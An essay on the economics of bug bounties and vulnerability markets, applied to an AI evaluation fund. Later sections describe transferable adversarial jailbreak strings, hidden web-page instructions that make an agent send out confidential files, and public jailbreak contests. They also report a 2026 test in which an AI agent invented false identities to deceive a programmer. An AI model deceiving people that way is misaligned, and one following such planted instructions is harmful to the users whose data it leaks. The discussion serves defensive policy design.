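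Fixing a flaw prevents harm only if an attacker would otherwise have used it. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (Atefi et al., 2023) examines this with data from Firefox and Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome. It looks at rediscovery, when different people independently find the same flaw. If researchers keep finding a flaw, an attacker probably will too.

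They also showed that the flaws outside researchers reported differed considerably from those that the companies' own staff found and those that attackers used. Outsiders find flaws that staff miss, which is a good argument for bounties, but they don't always look where attackers look. A company could pay more for the kinds of flaws that attackers favor.

Earlier estimates of rediscovery ranged from 1% to 9%, though some researchers thought it was more common. The rate affects how much a report is worth. If attackers could do $1 million of damage with a flaw and have a 5% chance of finding it before the company does, a report that leads to a repair is worth $50,000. If the chance is only 1%, the same report is worth $10,000. The rediscovery rate is an imperfect guide to this chance, because bounty hunters and attackers have different aims.

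### Who pays for bad reports

Someone who submits a bug report gains if it is valid and loses little if it isn't, but the company has to check it either way. Aron Laszka, Mingyi Zhao and Jens Grossklags analyzed this conflict of incentives in 2016, well before AI tools could write a convincing report.

Simple arithmetic shows why those tools made the problem worse. Let *R* be the reward, *c* the cost of preparing a report and *p* the chance that the report is valid. A person who cares only about money gains on average by submitting it when

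*pR* > *c*, or *p* > *c*/*R*.

If a bounty pays $1,000 and a report takes $100 worth of work, the report is worth submitting only if it has more than a 10% chance of being valid. If an AI tool writes the report for $1, a chance above 0.1% is enough. Doubling the reward would lower that threshold to 0.05%, so higher rewards can attract more junk reports unless the extra money goes only to outstanding ones.

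The company spends more on checking for each valid report when a smaller share of reports is valid. Suppose each report takes $200 of an engineer's time to check. If 15% of reports are valid, the company spends about $1,330 on checking for each valid one. If only 5% are valid, it spends $4,000, which may be more than the reward.

A company could charge for each submission. With a $50 fee, the same AI-written report would need about a 5% chance of earning a bounty to be worth submitting. But a fee would also deter an honest student who has found a real flaw, and collecting small payments from all over the world is a nuisance.

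### How curl ended its bounty

Daniel Stenberg, the programmer who leads curl, considered a fee and rejected it for roughly these reasons. Curl is a free program for transferring data, with perhaps 30 billion installations in everything from phones to kitchen equipment. Its bounty began in April 2019 and paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, or flaws that an attacker could exploit. The money came from the Internet Bug Bounty, a fund that several software companies finance.

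In earlier years, more than 15% of the reports to curl were real vulnerabilities. In 2025 the share fell below 5%, as people sent plausible reports that AI tools had invented. Stenberg asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports they stopped admitting it, according to LWN. Banning people didn't work well because they could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped a little. Curl stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026.

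The invalid reports largely went away. According to *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026), by April the share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities was back to 15–16%, and about twice as many reports were arriving as in 2025. These figures imply that curl was confirming at least six times as many vulnerabilities a month as in 2025, without paying for them.

No estimate of price elasticity would have predicted that. The likely explanation is that better AI tools made real flaws much easier to find at about the time curl dropped its rewards. Almost every report to curl now shows signs of AI use, and most are very good. Developers of Firefox, the Linux kernel, Python and many other projects told Stenberg they saw the same trend, so ending curl's bounty can't be the main cause.

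It may still have reduced the number of junk reports. Google kept paying bounties for flaws in its open-source software, and junk reports increased. *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Google stopped accepting reports of product flaws in that program on October 1, 2026, because of a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid". Google had already complained in March about reports of invented and trivial flaws, according to *Google praised AI for finding bugs* (Keverenge, 2026).

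This comparison weakly supports the view that money attracts bad reports, since it covers only two projects. HackerOne found that while reports to curl rose sharply, reports to other open-source projects that paid bounties, such as Ruby and Rails, stayed flat or fell slightly. Stenberg suspects that money was a big part of curl's problem but doesn't know why curl was affected more than the others.

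Some programs have tried to keep their rewards but restrict who can claim them. GitHub split its bounty into public and private schemes in July (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*). Requiring invitations keeps out people who send hundreds of careless reports, but also unknown people with good ideas, who are the main reason to have a bounty.

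### When repair becomes the bottleneck

Good reports have caused a different problem because they take so much work to handle. In his 2026 blog post *The pressure*, Stenberg describes receiving more than one security report a day, four to five times the rate of 2024. The curl team has to verify each claim and judge its importance. If the flaw is real, they also write a fix, work out when the flaw first appeared and publish a warning. Stenberg was spending nearly every working day on these reports and considering shorter hours for health reasons.

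All the vulnerabilities found in curl in the past few years were of low or medium severity, and the last serious one dates from October 2023. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026) reports that an AI scan produced 45 findings. The team judged five to be vulnerabilities, 36 ordinary bugs, three not bugs at all, and one dangerously wrong because the suggested repair would have created the flaw described in the finding.

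Even so, most of those findings were useful. *Mythos Finds a Curl Vulnerability* (2026), another of Stenberg's posts, credits AI tools with 200 to 300 bug fixes in curl over eight to ten months. Probably a dozen or more of those bugs were confirmed vulnerabilities.

The Internet Bug Bounty has run into the same shortage of repair work. It had paid more than $1.5 million since 2012, with 80% for people who found flaws and 20% to support repairs, according to CSO Online's *Internet Bug Bounty program hits pause on payouts* (2026). HackerOne, which runs it, stopped taking submissions in spring 2026 because AI was producing reports faster than projects could assess them and repair the flaws, according to Privacy Guides' *HackerOne Pauses Internet Bug Bounty* (2026).

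Paying people to find flaws made sense when finding them was the hard part. If a project already has 50 confirmed flaws waiting for repair, another report does little good until someone has time to deal with it. A fund facing such a backlog should move money from the people who find flaws to those who check and fix them.

### The right price when discovery is cheap

A reward has to cover a researcher's costs, including those of failed searches, and it shouldn't exceed the harm that a repair prevents. AI lowers these costs, and it also raises the harm that a repair prevents, because attackers can use the same tools. Stenberg already sees different people report the same flaw in detail, which suggests that rediscovery has become more common.

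If a flaw could cause $1 million of damage and AI raises the chance that attackers find it first from 5% to 50%, repairing it is worth $500,000 instead of $50,000. But if anyone can find it with a $20 scan, the company has no reason to pay a stranger thousands of dollars. It can run the scan itself, or offer a small reward that plenty of people would still accept. When flaws are cheap to find, companies therefore have reason to spend more on security in total but less on each easy flaw.

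Google's recent decisions partly follow this logic. It paid a record $17.1 million to 747 researchers in 2025, over 40% more than the year before, according to TechRadar. In spring 2026 it cut some Android and Chrome rewards but expected its total payments to rise, as Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs* reported.

Google may have cut Chrome bug bounties too far. In October, it raised the basic reward for memory corruption, a common type of serious flaw, from $500 to $2,000 and offered up to $20,000 for high-impact flaws (Gangwar, 2026, *Google will pay you up to $20,000 for Chrome security bugs*). Kovacs (2026), in *Google Partially Reverses Chrome Bug Bounty Cuts*, described the new rewards as a focus on complex flaws. Nobody outside Google can tell whether good reports had become scarce or the company wanted a different mix of reports.

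Google's top bounties are still large. It paid the security company XBOW $250,000 for a complete attack on Chrome that XBOW's researchers had built in six days with an OpenAI model (Cubbins, 2026, *Google pays record $250,000 bounty for AI-assisted Chrome exploit*). In November it offered the same amount for design flaws that would give an attacker full control of its cloud systems (Arghire, 2026, *Google Introduces $250,000 Root-in-Cloud Bug Bounty Reward*).

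XBOW's reward works out at over $40,000 a day, far more than most experts charge. It could still be reasonable, since other teams may have tried and failed, and criminals or governments might have paid well for the same attack. But if many teams can soon find such attacks in a week, Google could offer less and still receive the reports.

Rewards can also depend on how much work a report saves the people who receive it. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026), a paper on the economics of AI-assisted bug finding, expects bounties to pay "not for generated suspicion but for review-package quality." A good package would include a test that reproduces the flaw, evidence of what an attacker could do, and, where possible, a working fix. Google's open-source program already refers people to a separate scheme that pays for security improvements.

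If an AI evaluation fund announced a public bounty, it would probably receive machine-written reports from the first day. If it received 5,000 reports and each cost $200 to check, it would spend $1 million before paying any rewards. It could start with invited testers, accept strangers' reports only with evidence that a computer can check, and limit how many reports each person may submit until one proves valid. It should also set aside money for checking before it advertises any rewards, and pause submissions when the queue grows too long.

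## What markets for software vulnerabilities show about price and secrecy

Anyone who finds a flaw in Chrome can report it to Google for a bounty. Brokers, governments and criminals also buy flaws, and they usually want those flaws to stay unfixed. An AI evaluation fund that paid strangers for findings might have to compete with buyers like these.

### Who buys an unpatched flaw

Suppose a researcher works out how to take over an iPhone by sending it a message that the owner never has to open. A flaw like this, which the vendor hasn't yet fixed, is a zero-day, and a program that uses it to break in is an exploit. The researcher could sell to:

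- Apple, which would repair the flaw
- a defensive reseller such as the Zero Day Initiative, which tells Apple and protects its own clients until the repair is ready
- a broker such as Crowdfense, in the United Arab Emirates, which sells exploits to institutional clients and doesn't tell Apple
- a government agency that wants to read someone's messages
- criminals who want to steal money or data.

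Brokers advertise the highest prices. ForkLog lists Crowdfense's current top offers, and SecurityWeek reported a $20 million offer from Operation Zero, a Russian broker. Apple raised its top reward to $2 million in late 2025, and bonuses can bring the total above $5 million.

| Buyer | What it wants or bought | Amount | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation Zero | Complete attack on a phone | Up to $20 million | Offer |
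| Crowdfense | iPhone attack that needs no click | Up to $7 million | Offer |
| Crowdfense | Android attack that needs no click | Up to $5 million | Offer |
| Apple | iPhone attack as powerful as commercial spyware | Up to $2 million before bonuses | Offer |
| FBI | Way into one locked iPhone | $900,000 | Reported payment |
| Google | Android attack using five flaws | $605,000 | Payment |
| Google | Complete attack on Chrome | $250,000 | Payment |

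Brokers' advertised prices are weaker evidence than actual payments. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026) ranks a broker's price list well below a leaked invoice or a government's own statement. A broker gets free publicity from advertising a huge price and may never pay it. But Operation Zero's chief executive has said that rivals probably pay more than their public lists show. The top prices are also only for flaws in phones. Trend Micro's *How State-Sponsored Actors Exploit Your Perimeter* found that Crowdfense offers much less for flaws in edge devices, which connect a company's network to the internet.

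Many researchers don't take the highest offer. *International Vulnerability Purchase Program* (Frei and Artes, 2013) reports that the Zero Day Initiative and a similar program had bought an average of 17% of the flaws in major vendors' products, although both paid much less than the black market. Between 2006 and mid-2010, researchers privately reported about 64% of the flaws in Microsoft's products so that the company could fix them first. Microsoft didn't start a bounty program until 2013, so most of these researchers can't have reported the flaws for Microsoft's money.

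Some sellers would fear prison. In 2026 an American court jailed a former executive of the defense company L3Harris for selling exploits to a Russian broker, according to CyberScoop. Others may worry about who ends up with the exploit. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026) describes one set of iPhone exploits that several surveillance companies and suspected government hackers used in separate campaigns. In another case, Google suspected "an active market for 'second hand' zero-day exploits."

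A vendor or a public fund can therefore pay less than a broker and still attract people who want to stay within the law. But it can't count on getting the flaws that are worth millions.

### Using the price to measure security

Buyers of software can't easily tell which of two browsers is more secure. In 2002 the computer scientist Stuart Schechter proposed a market to help them. The vendor would offer a small reward for a new flaw and raise the reward until somebody reported one. It would then pay and reset the reward for the next flaw.

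Suppose a browser vendor offers a reward for finding a flaw, starting at $1,000 and rising by $1,000 a day. If somebody claims it on the third day, flaws in that browser are cheap to find. If it reaches $60,000 unclaimed, finding a flaw probably costs even a good tester about that much. Customers could compare the reward with the one for a rival browser, and the vendor would have to pay only slightly more than the lowest amount any tester would accept.

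Andy Ozment argued in 2004 that Schechter's market was really an auction, and used auction theory to improve its design. Testers compete by deciding how long to wait before reporting a flaw. A tester who finds a flaw on day three could wait until day 30 to report it and earn $30,000, but would get nothing if a rival reported it on day 29. The price is a good measure of security only if testers fear that a rival will report first. If two people seldom find the same flaw, testers can wait with little risk, and the browser will look safer than it is.

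An AI fund could try this with a narrow task, such as getting a model to explain one specified dangerous procedure. The public would easily understand a reward that rose to $40,000 for one model and $2,000 for another. The reward would measure how hard the safeguards are to beat, but not how much harm would result from beating them.

### When the middleman gains from a leak

*Market for Software Vulnerabilities?* (Kannan and Telang, 2005) models a company that pays researchers for software flaws and earns the money back by selling early warnings to subscribers. The paper compares this company with CERT, a public body that collected reports from unpaid volunteers and warned everyone for free.

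The software in the model has one flaw, and an honest researcher and a hacker both look for it. Let *a* be the chance that the researcher would find it during the software's life, and *b* the same chance for the hacker. Then

chance that the researcher finds it first = *a*(1 − *b*/2)

chance that the hacker finds it first = *b*(1 − *a*/2)

With *a* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.4, the researcher has a 0.48 probability of winning and the hacker has a 0.28 probability. If the hacker wins, everyone suffers the attack. If the researcher wins, the company warns its subscribers and then decides what to tell everyone else.

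If the company keeps the flaw secret until the vendor repairs it, a subscription helps only when the researcher finds the flaw first and the hacker would have found it later. The chance of this is *ab*/2, or 0.12. If the company leaks the flaw, the hacker can use every flaw the researcher reports, so the chance that a subscription prevents an attack rises to 0.48, which makes the subscription four times as valuable. The most profitable fee in the model is proportional to that value, so the company can charge four times as much if the two chances stay the same. At that fee only a third of users subscribe, and the leak exposes the other two thirds to attack.

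A company that is free to leak flaws almost always leaves users worse off than CERT does. This can be true even if CERT receives no reports, in which case users would be better off with no market at all. If the law forbids leaks, the company serves users better than CERT does when few volunteers report flaws. It serves them worse when many do, because its fee still excludes most users.

Kannan and Telang found that the best arrangement was a public body that pays researchers and warns everyone for free. It should pay less when volunteers find flaws easily, and nothing beyond a certain point. Curl seems to have reached that point in 2026, when good reports kept arriving after it stopped paying for them.

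In the model, public rewards lead hackers to search less, because they are more likely to lose the race to find a vulnerability. But this result assumes that the honest researcher would never sell to a hacker, and a broker's offer of $7 million is a strong reason to doubt that.

The defensive resellers have mostly not behaved like the company that leaks. According to Krebs on Security (2013), they keep flaws secret until the vendor has a fix. Sam Ransbotham, Sabyasachi Mitra and Jon Ramsey studied two years of security alerts and found that attackers were less likely to exploit flaws that came through such programs. Exploitation of those flaws also spread less widely and involved fewer attempts. This is good evidence against the fear that paying for flaws inevitably leads to leaks. It doesn't show that the brokers, who sell flaws for use in attacks, are harmless. The defensive programs also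 choose which flaws to buy, so their purchases may differ from other flaws in ways that are hard to measure.

An AI evaluation fund should avoid selling early access to its findings. If banks could pay to read a report on a dangerous flaw a month before the public, the fund would earn more when the public was in more danger. A levy would give the fund income without relying on subscribers, making it more like the public body in Kannan and Telang's model.

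### Deadlines for repair

A vendor that learns of a flaw privately may delay fixing it, because repairs cost money and customers don't know they are at risk. Many researchers therefore set a deadline, after which they publish the flaw whether or not the vendor has fixed it.

In a 2010 study, Ashish Arora and colleagues found that software vendors were nearly two and a half times as likely to release a repair at any given moment once the flaw was public. Vendors also responded faster to severe flaws. But publishing a flaw before a repair exists also helps attackers, so the best deadline for publication depends on how long a competent vendor needs to repair it. Frei and Artes suggested 60 days, with extensions for very complex problems.

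Governments have a conflict of interest over software flaws because they use them for spying. The United States has an official procedure for deciding whether an agency should tell the vendor about a flaw or keep it secret. If a government ran the AI fund, an intelligence agency might ask the fund to keep secret a way to manipulate a foreign company's model. The law should require the fund to tell the affected developer about every flaw it confirms.

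### How often two people find the same flaw

How much the fund should pay for a flaw depends partly on the rediscovery rate, which two 2017 studies estimated quite differently.

In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) studied serious flaws reported to software vendors. They counted a rediscovery when a second party reported the same flaw before the public learned of it. In the RAND report *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) studied a private group's collection of more than 200 exploits from 2002 to 2016. They counted how often other people found the underlying flaws and made them public.

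| Flaws | Share that others found |
|---|---|
| Reported flaws in Android | 21.9% |
| Reported flaws in Firefox | 14% |
| Reported flaws in Chrome | 10.8% |
| Reported flaws in OpenSSL, an encryption library | 3.4% |
| Private exploits, within 90 days | 0.87% |
| Private exploits, within a year | 5.76% |
| Private exploits, over 14 years | 40% |

The first version of Herr and colleagues' study mistakenly counted some repeat reports of the same flaw from Google's automated testing system as rediscoveries. CyberSecPolitics (2017), a security blog, pointed out the mistake after checking the published data. Herr and colleagues then checked the Chrome duplicates by hand and counted only those from different parties, which lowered the rediscovery rate a little. They also withdrew a claim that their rates applied to the secret flaws held by the NSA, an American spy agency, as they explained in Lawfare's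 *What You See Is What You Get*.

Part of the remaining difference comes from who was looking. People who report flaws to vendors often use the same automated tools, so they find the same flaws. Ablon and Bogart suggest that private exploit developers look for different flaws and use different methods, such as reading code by hand. The length of observation also matters. Herr and colleagues could observe rediscoveries only until a flaw became public, and more than 60% of those in Chrome and Android came within a month of the first report, whereas the private exploits lasted an average of 6.9 years.

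Neither study measures exactly what a fund would need to know. If a Russian agency found one of the private group's flaws and kept it secret, Ablon and Bogart couldn't count it. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* makes a similar point and adds that the group's collection of flaws was small and may have been unusual.

The private group had also bought some exploits from outsiders, and these lasted only 1.4 years on average. Flaws that people offer for sale may be easier to find, or the sellers may have sold them more than once. Either would make the flaws a fund could buy more likely than average to reach an attacker, and so more worth buying.

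Still, the RAND figures are a reason to doubt that buying flaws would disarm attackers. If attackers secretly held 100 flaws like these, honest researchers would make only about six of them public in a year. A much bigger search would find more, and AI tools have probably raised the rate since 2017. But attackers can replace the flaws they lose if the software contains many more.

### The plan to buy every flaw

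In 2013, Frei and Artes proposed an international program that would buy every new flaw that posed a risk, in any product, for more than criminals would pay. The program would tell the vendor about each flaw and later publish the details. They suggested several ways to finance it, including a tax on software, so their plan is the closest precedent for a levy that pays for findings. No government seems to have adopted it.

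They estimated the cost by pricing every flaw published in 2012 at $150,000:

| Vendor | Flaws | Cost | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 427 | $64.1 million | 0.173% |
| Apple | 303 | $45.5 million | 0.028% |
| Google | 279 | $41.9 million | 0.084% |
| Microsoft | 173 | $26.0 million | 0.036% |
| Adobe | 146 | $21.9 million | 0.497% |
| Whole software industry | 5,218 | $783 million | 0.268% |

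Paying less for minor flaws would cut the total by about a quarter. Even the full price looks small compared with these companies' revenue, though Apple earns most of its money from devices and Google from advertising.

The case for the program based on cybercrime losses is weaker than Frei and Artes suggest. They say the program would be worthwhile even if it reduced losses by only 10%. If cybercrime costs $100 billion a year, that would save $10 billion, which easily justifies the program. At their low estimate of $10 billion, it would save $1 billion, and the program would cost more than it saved if the high price attracted just 30% more flaws. Even the weak response to rewards in HackerOne's data would imply a larger increase, if it held as rewards rose from $1,000 to $150,000. Fixing the extra flaws would prevent some harm, but only if vendors could keep up.

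The program is also supposed to outbid criminals, who won't pay more for a flaw than it will bring in. The public can afford to pay up to the losses that a repair prevents, which are usually far larger. This argument works well for criminals but not for governments, which buy exploits to spy on people and don't need to make a profit. Crowdfense's top offer is now almost 47 times the $150,000 that Frei and Artes considered generous.

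Other objections concern the people who would search for flaws. BizTech's *Bug Bounties Aren't Always the Best Solution for Software Vulnerabilities* (2015) reports a warning from Katie Moussouris, who created Microsoft's bounty program, that very high rewards would tempt good developers to hunt for flaws, leaving too few to repair them. Readers of Krebs on Security suggested that a tester hired to examine a company's software could leave a flaw out of the report and sell it to the program, or that a programmer could plant a flaw and share the reward with a friend.

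High prices could also attract people who don't care which side they sell to. Someone who learns to find flaws because the program pays $150,000 can sell the best ones to a broker instead. A seller might also sell a flaw to criminals first and then to the program, and the criminals could use it until the repair arrived. No one has tested how common this would be at such prices, and the favorable results on defensive resellers come from much cheaper purchases.

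Robert Graham, who ran a security company, doubted that flaws in commercial software cause most of the damage. Many breaches begin with stolen passwords or badly configured servers, and buying flaws from researchers doesn't prevent those. Graham liked bounties but opposed a law requiring software companies to pay them, because he thought it would make the companies more cautious about new products.

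An AI fund can still use two ideas from the plan. Frei and Artes wanted several regional centers to receive reports and share records, so that no government could hide a flaw or keep it for itself. They also wanted to publish how quickly each vendor fixed flaws. Both measures would be cheap, and neither requires the fund to buy everything.

### What carries over to AI models

A jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards, can work on models from companies that share no code, whereas a flaw in Chrome usually affects only Chrome and browsers built from the same code. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues used small open-weight models to construct nonsensical-looking strings of text that made those models answer harmful requests. The same strings often worked on OpenAI's GPT-3.5. They worked in about half of the attempts on GPT-4 but only about 2% of those on Anthropic's Claude 2. These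 models are old, and the rates for current ones will differ.

Jailbreaks that transfer between models are a good reason for a common fund. If one finding helps five developers, a fund could pay for it once and tell all five. But Zou's results varied between models, and a jailbreak that works on one may barely affect another, so the fund would also have to test each model separately.

Repair is harder to define for AI models than for ordinary software. A programmer can often fix a software flaw by changing a few lines of code, then rerun the exploit to check that it fails. A developer can train a model to refuse a jailbreak or add a filter that catches it, but a slightly different wording may still work. A repair can also make the model refuse harmless requests, and the developer can't apply it to copies of open weights that people have already downloaded.

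A publication deadline speeds up repairs only if the developer knows how to make them. For a weakness that nobody can fix, publishing the exact prompt after 60 days would mostly help people who want to misuse the model. The fund could instead publish the type of weakness and how often the attack worked, without the prompt.

It is also unclear when two jailbreaks are the same finding. For software, two reports usually describe one flaw if a single repair stops both attacks. The fund could apply that test to models, but it would have to wait for the developer's repair, and the answer would sometimes differ between models. Without such a rule, a person could change a few words and sell the same weakness 50 times. Buying every jailbreak at a fixed price could therefore cost almost any amount, whereas Frei and Artes had a list of 5,218 flaws to multiply by a price.

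The fund would probably face less competition from outside buyers than Apple does. No major broker seems to advertise large sums for ordinary jailbreaks. A jailbreak may not last long, because the developer of a closed model can watch for suspicious requests and close the customer's account. A criminal can also download an open-weight model for free and remove its safeguards, so there is little reason to pay $1 million for a jailbreak unless the closed model is much more capable.

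Brokers are more likely to buy attacks on AI agents. Someone could hide instructions in a web page that make a company's agent send confidential files to a stranger. Like a software exploit, this attack works against a victim who has something worth stealing, and the same governments and criminals would want it. They would also pay for a way to break into a developer's servers and copy the weights. The fund couldn't match a broker's price for many findings of this kind, but developers have their own reasons to pay well for them.

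A software exploit is of little use once everyone has installed the patch, but some AI findings remain dangerous after the developer fixes the model. If a tester proves that a model is unsafe by getting it to write correct instructions for making a pathogen, fixing the model doesn't make those instructions harmless. A large public reward would encourage strangers to produce many such documents. The fund should give this work only to vetted teams using secure computers, and pay them for their time.

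## Which findings the fund should reward

Paying evaluators for their time makes sense well beyond pathogen tests, because much of what they learn about a model isn't a flaw that anyone could sell. A team might confirm another team's result, discover that a company ignored its own safety plan, or search for a month and find nothing.

### What evaluators produce

| Finding | Example | Can someone else check it? | Can anyone grade its severity? | Who gains most |
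|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure of a safeguard | A prompt gets the model to explain a forbidden procedure | Yes, by repeating the prompt | Fairly well | The developer, which can block the prompt |
| Dangerous capability | The model can plan an attack on a power grid | Yes, with experts and secure computers | Only by comparison with other tools | Governments and possible victims |
| Tendency | The model lies when it can't finish a task | Partly, because behavior depends on the setting | Poorly | Everyone who relies on the model |
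| Weakness in company practice | Staff skip a test that the safety plan requires | Yes, with documents and interviews | Roughly | Customers and regulators |
| Replication | A second team repeats a published test | Yes, by repeating it again | As well as for the original | Readers of the original report |
| Better test method | A program finds jailbreaks automatically | Yes, by trying it on other models | Doesn't apply | Other evaluators |
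| Null result | A month of searching turns up no flaw | Partly, by searching again | Doesn't apply | Customers choosing a model |

Even a failed safeguard can be hard to verify, because a model may answer the same prompt differently each time. OpenAI's public Safety Bug Bounty accepts attacks in which a stranger's text takes control of a customer's AI agent, but only if they work at least half the time (OpenAI, 2026). That rule is easy to check, but it excludes an attack that works one time in ten, which would still hurt about 100 people if a criminal tried it on 1,000.

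The severity of a capability depends on what attackers can already do. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A model that found it before anyone else would have been alarming, but security scanners now detect it, so a model that finds it today gives attackers nothing new. A capability's grade therefore needs to include the date it was assigned.

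Tendencies are the hardest to judge. In a test in July 2026, an AI agent invented false identities to deceive a real programmer. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which ran the test, could not be certain when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world (*Incident Report*, 2026). How worried people should be depends largely on whether the agent lied to a person or believed it was playing a part in an exercise.

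Developers already have a reason to pay for reports of failed safeguards, because they can use them to block attacks and improve their products. They have much less reason to pay for evidence that their staff skipped a test, or for a replication of an embarrassing result. The fund should spend most of its money on findings that developers are unlikely to pay for.

### Why rewards for easy counts draw effort away

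Suppose the fund pays a team $20,000 for every jailbreak it finds. The team could instead study whether the model hides its mistakes, which might matter more but produces nothing to count. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, explains why a bonus like this can do harm. While the team works on the study, it gives up the money it could have earned by finding jailbreaks.

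Their model has a worker who divides effort between a task that the employer can measure and one that it can't. The symbols are:

- α, the bonus per unit of measured output
- B₁ and B₂, the value to the employer of a little more effort on the measured and the unmeasured task
- C₁₁ and C₂₂, how quickly each task becomes more burdensome as the worker does more of it
- C₁₂, how much more burdensome one task becomes when the worker does more of the other
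- r, how much the worker dislikes risk
- σ², the amount of luck in the measured results.

The best bonus for the employer to offer is

α = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

Let B₁, C₁₁, C₂₂ and rσ² all equal 1. If the two tasks don't compete for the worker's energy (C₁₂ = 0), the best bonus is 0.5. If they do compete (C₁₂ = 0.5), the best bonus falls to about 0.29 when the tasks are equally valuable, and to zero when the unmeasured task is twice as valuable as the measured one. More luck also lowers the best bonus whenever that bonus is above zero, and finding flaws involves a lot of luck.

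Paying no bonus works only if people do decent work for a flat fee. Holmström and Milgrom assume they will, up to a point, and evaluators who care about their reputation probably would. Larger rewards also seem to draw attention away from other work, since Google's ordinary applications got a smaller share of the reports after it raised its top bounties.

Holmström and Milgrom also suggest assigning measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people. An AI fund could let outsiders compete for jailbreak prizes and pay other teams a flat fee to study deception or company practice, with no bonus to distract them.

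### What happens when only flaws earn money

Suppose a test costs $100,000 and has a 20% chance of finding a serious flaw. If the fund pays only for flaws, the prize has to be $500,000 for a team to break even on average. Ten tests would then cost the fund $1 million on average, the same as buying them outright. But a team that ran all ten would have an 11% chance of winning nothing and losing $1 million. Most nonprofits couldn't take that risk, so the fund would have to offer more or rely on rich testing firms.

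A fixed prize also encourages testers to choose the models most likely to have flaws. If testing a carefully built model has only a 5% chance of finding a flaw, the expected payout from a $500,000 prize is $25,000, which is too little to justify a $100,000 test.

The larger loss is information. On average, eight of the ten tests find nothing, and nobody pays the teams to write those up. A hospital comparing two models with no reported flaws can't tell that five teams have tested one and no team has tested the other.

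Suppose half of all models have a serious flaw, and a test catches an existing flaw 40% of the time. That gives the 20% chance of success in the example. Each published null result then lowers the chance that the model has a flaw:

| Tests that found nothing | Chance that the model has a serious flaw |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 38% |
| 2 | 26% |
| 5 | 7% |

The 7% figure holds only if the five teams searched in different ways. If they all ran the same standard test, they would probably all miss the same flaw.

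Without payment, few teams would write up their null results. In 2014 Annie Franco, Neil Malhotra and Gabor Simonovits tracked 221 social-science studies that had gone through one American research program. Researchers were 60 percentage points more likely to write up strong results than null ones, and strong results were 40 points more likely to be published.

A report of no flaws is useful only if it describes the search. It should state the model version, the access the team had, the methods it tried and the hours it spent. Without these details, readers can't tell whether experts searched for a month or an intern searched for an afternoon.

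### What AI bounties have bought

Anthropic's early jailbreak bounty produced one of the better null results in the field. The company offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of its prototype filter, meaning a single method of getting a model to answer all ten forbidden questions. According to MSPoweruser's *You won't easily jailbreak Anthropic's Claude AI models anymore*, Anthropic reported that 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying over two months. None succeeded, and because Anthropic published the hours, readers could judge how hard people had tried. A full $15,000 payout would have come to at most $5 for each hour the group spent.

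But Anthropic acknowledged that the prototype also refused too many harmless requests and cost a lot to run. The company revised it and held a public challenge in February 2025. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that this time four teams won a total of $55,000 within a week, and one of them got through all eight levels with a universal jailbreak. The challenge had more participants and a different system, so it doesn't contradict the earlier result, but it does show that a null result for one version may reveal little about the next.

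Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* later announced rewards of up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of an unreleased system. Testing before release is more useful to the public because the company can still change the system before anyone depends on it.

OpenAI has run similar contests on biological and chemical risks, beginning with *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) for ChatGPT agent. *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for one prompt that got answers to all ten test questions, and $10,000 to the first team that needed several prompts. *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) kept the top prize but cut the questions to five. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) made the program permanent and doubled the top reward to $50,000.

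Participants in OpenAI's program have to apply and sign a confidentiality agreement that covers "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications" (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026, *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*). OpenAI learns what to repair, but a participant who tries for a month without success can't tell the public.

Anthropic's newer program for cybersecurity jailbreaks has nearly the opposite terms. Anyone can submit a report without signing a confidentiality agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish after agreeing on timing with Anthropic. But the program pays nothing, so researchers can have either money or the freedom to publish, and an independent fund could offer both.

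### Contests open to the public

In 2021, Twitter held an early contest for finding a different kind of harm. It published its picture-cropping code and invited people at DEF CON, a hacking conference, to look for bias. The prizes totaled only $7,000. Bogdan Kulynych won the top prize, $3,500, by altering computer-generated faces and showing that the program preferred those that looked slimmer, younger and lighter-skinned. Other entrants found that it tended to crop out people with white hair and favored English text over Arabic. Twitter's judges scored entries partly by how many people the harm could affect, so findings unrelated to hacking can be graded. It also helped that entrants could run the code themselves.

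At a much larger event hosted by DEF CON in 2023, participants each had 50 minutes to try to make chatbots from several companies give false, biased or otherwise harmful answers. In 2025 the security company Gray Swan, with support from the UK institute, ran a contest in which people tried to make AI agents break their rules.

| Event | People | Rewards | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's prototype bounty | 183 | Up to $15,000 offered | No universal jailbreak |
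| Anthropic's public challenge | 339 | $55,000 paid | Over 300,000 chats and one universal jailbreak |
| DEF CON, 2023 | About 2,200 | Graphics cards for top scorers | Over 17,000 conversations with eight models |
| Gray Swan, 2025 | Nearly 2,000 | $171,800 in prizes | Over 60,000 successful attacks on 22 agents |

Gray Swan's contest paid less than $3 in prizes for each successful attack, which is very cheap, and developers can learn about shared weaknesses from attacks that work on several agents. But the 60,000 successes came from about 1.8 million attempts, many of them variations on the same idea, and the count doesn't measure how much harm any of them could do. Contests like this are useful for comparing models under equal conditions, but not for finding out whether a company follows its safety plan, because the entrants see only the model.

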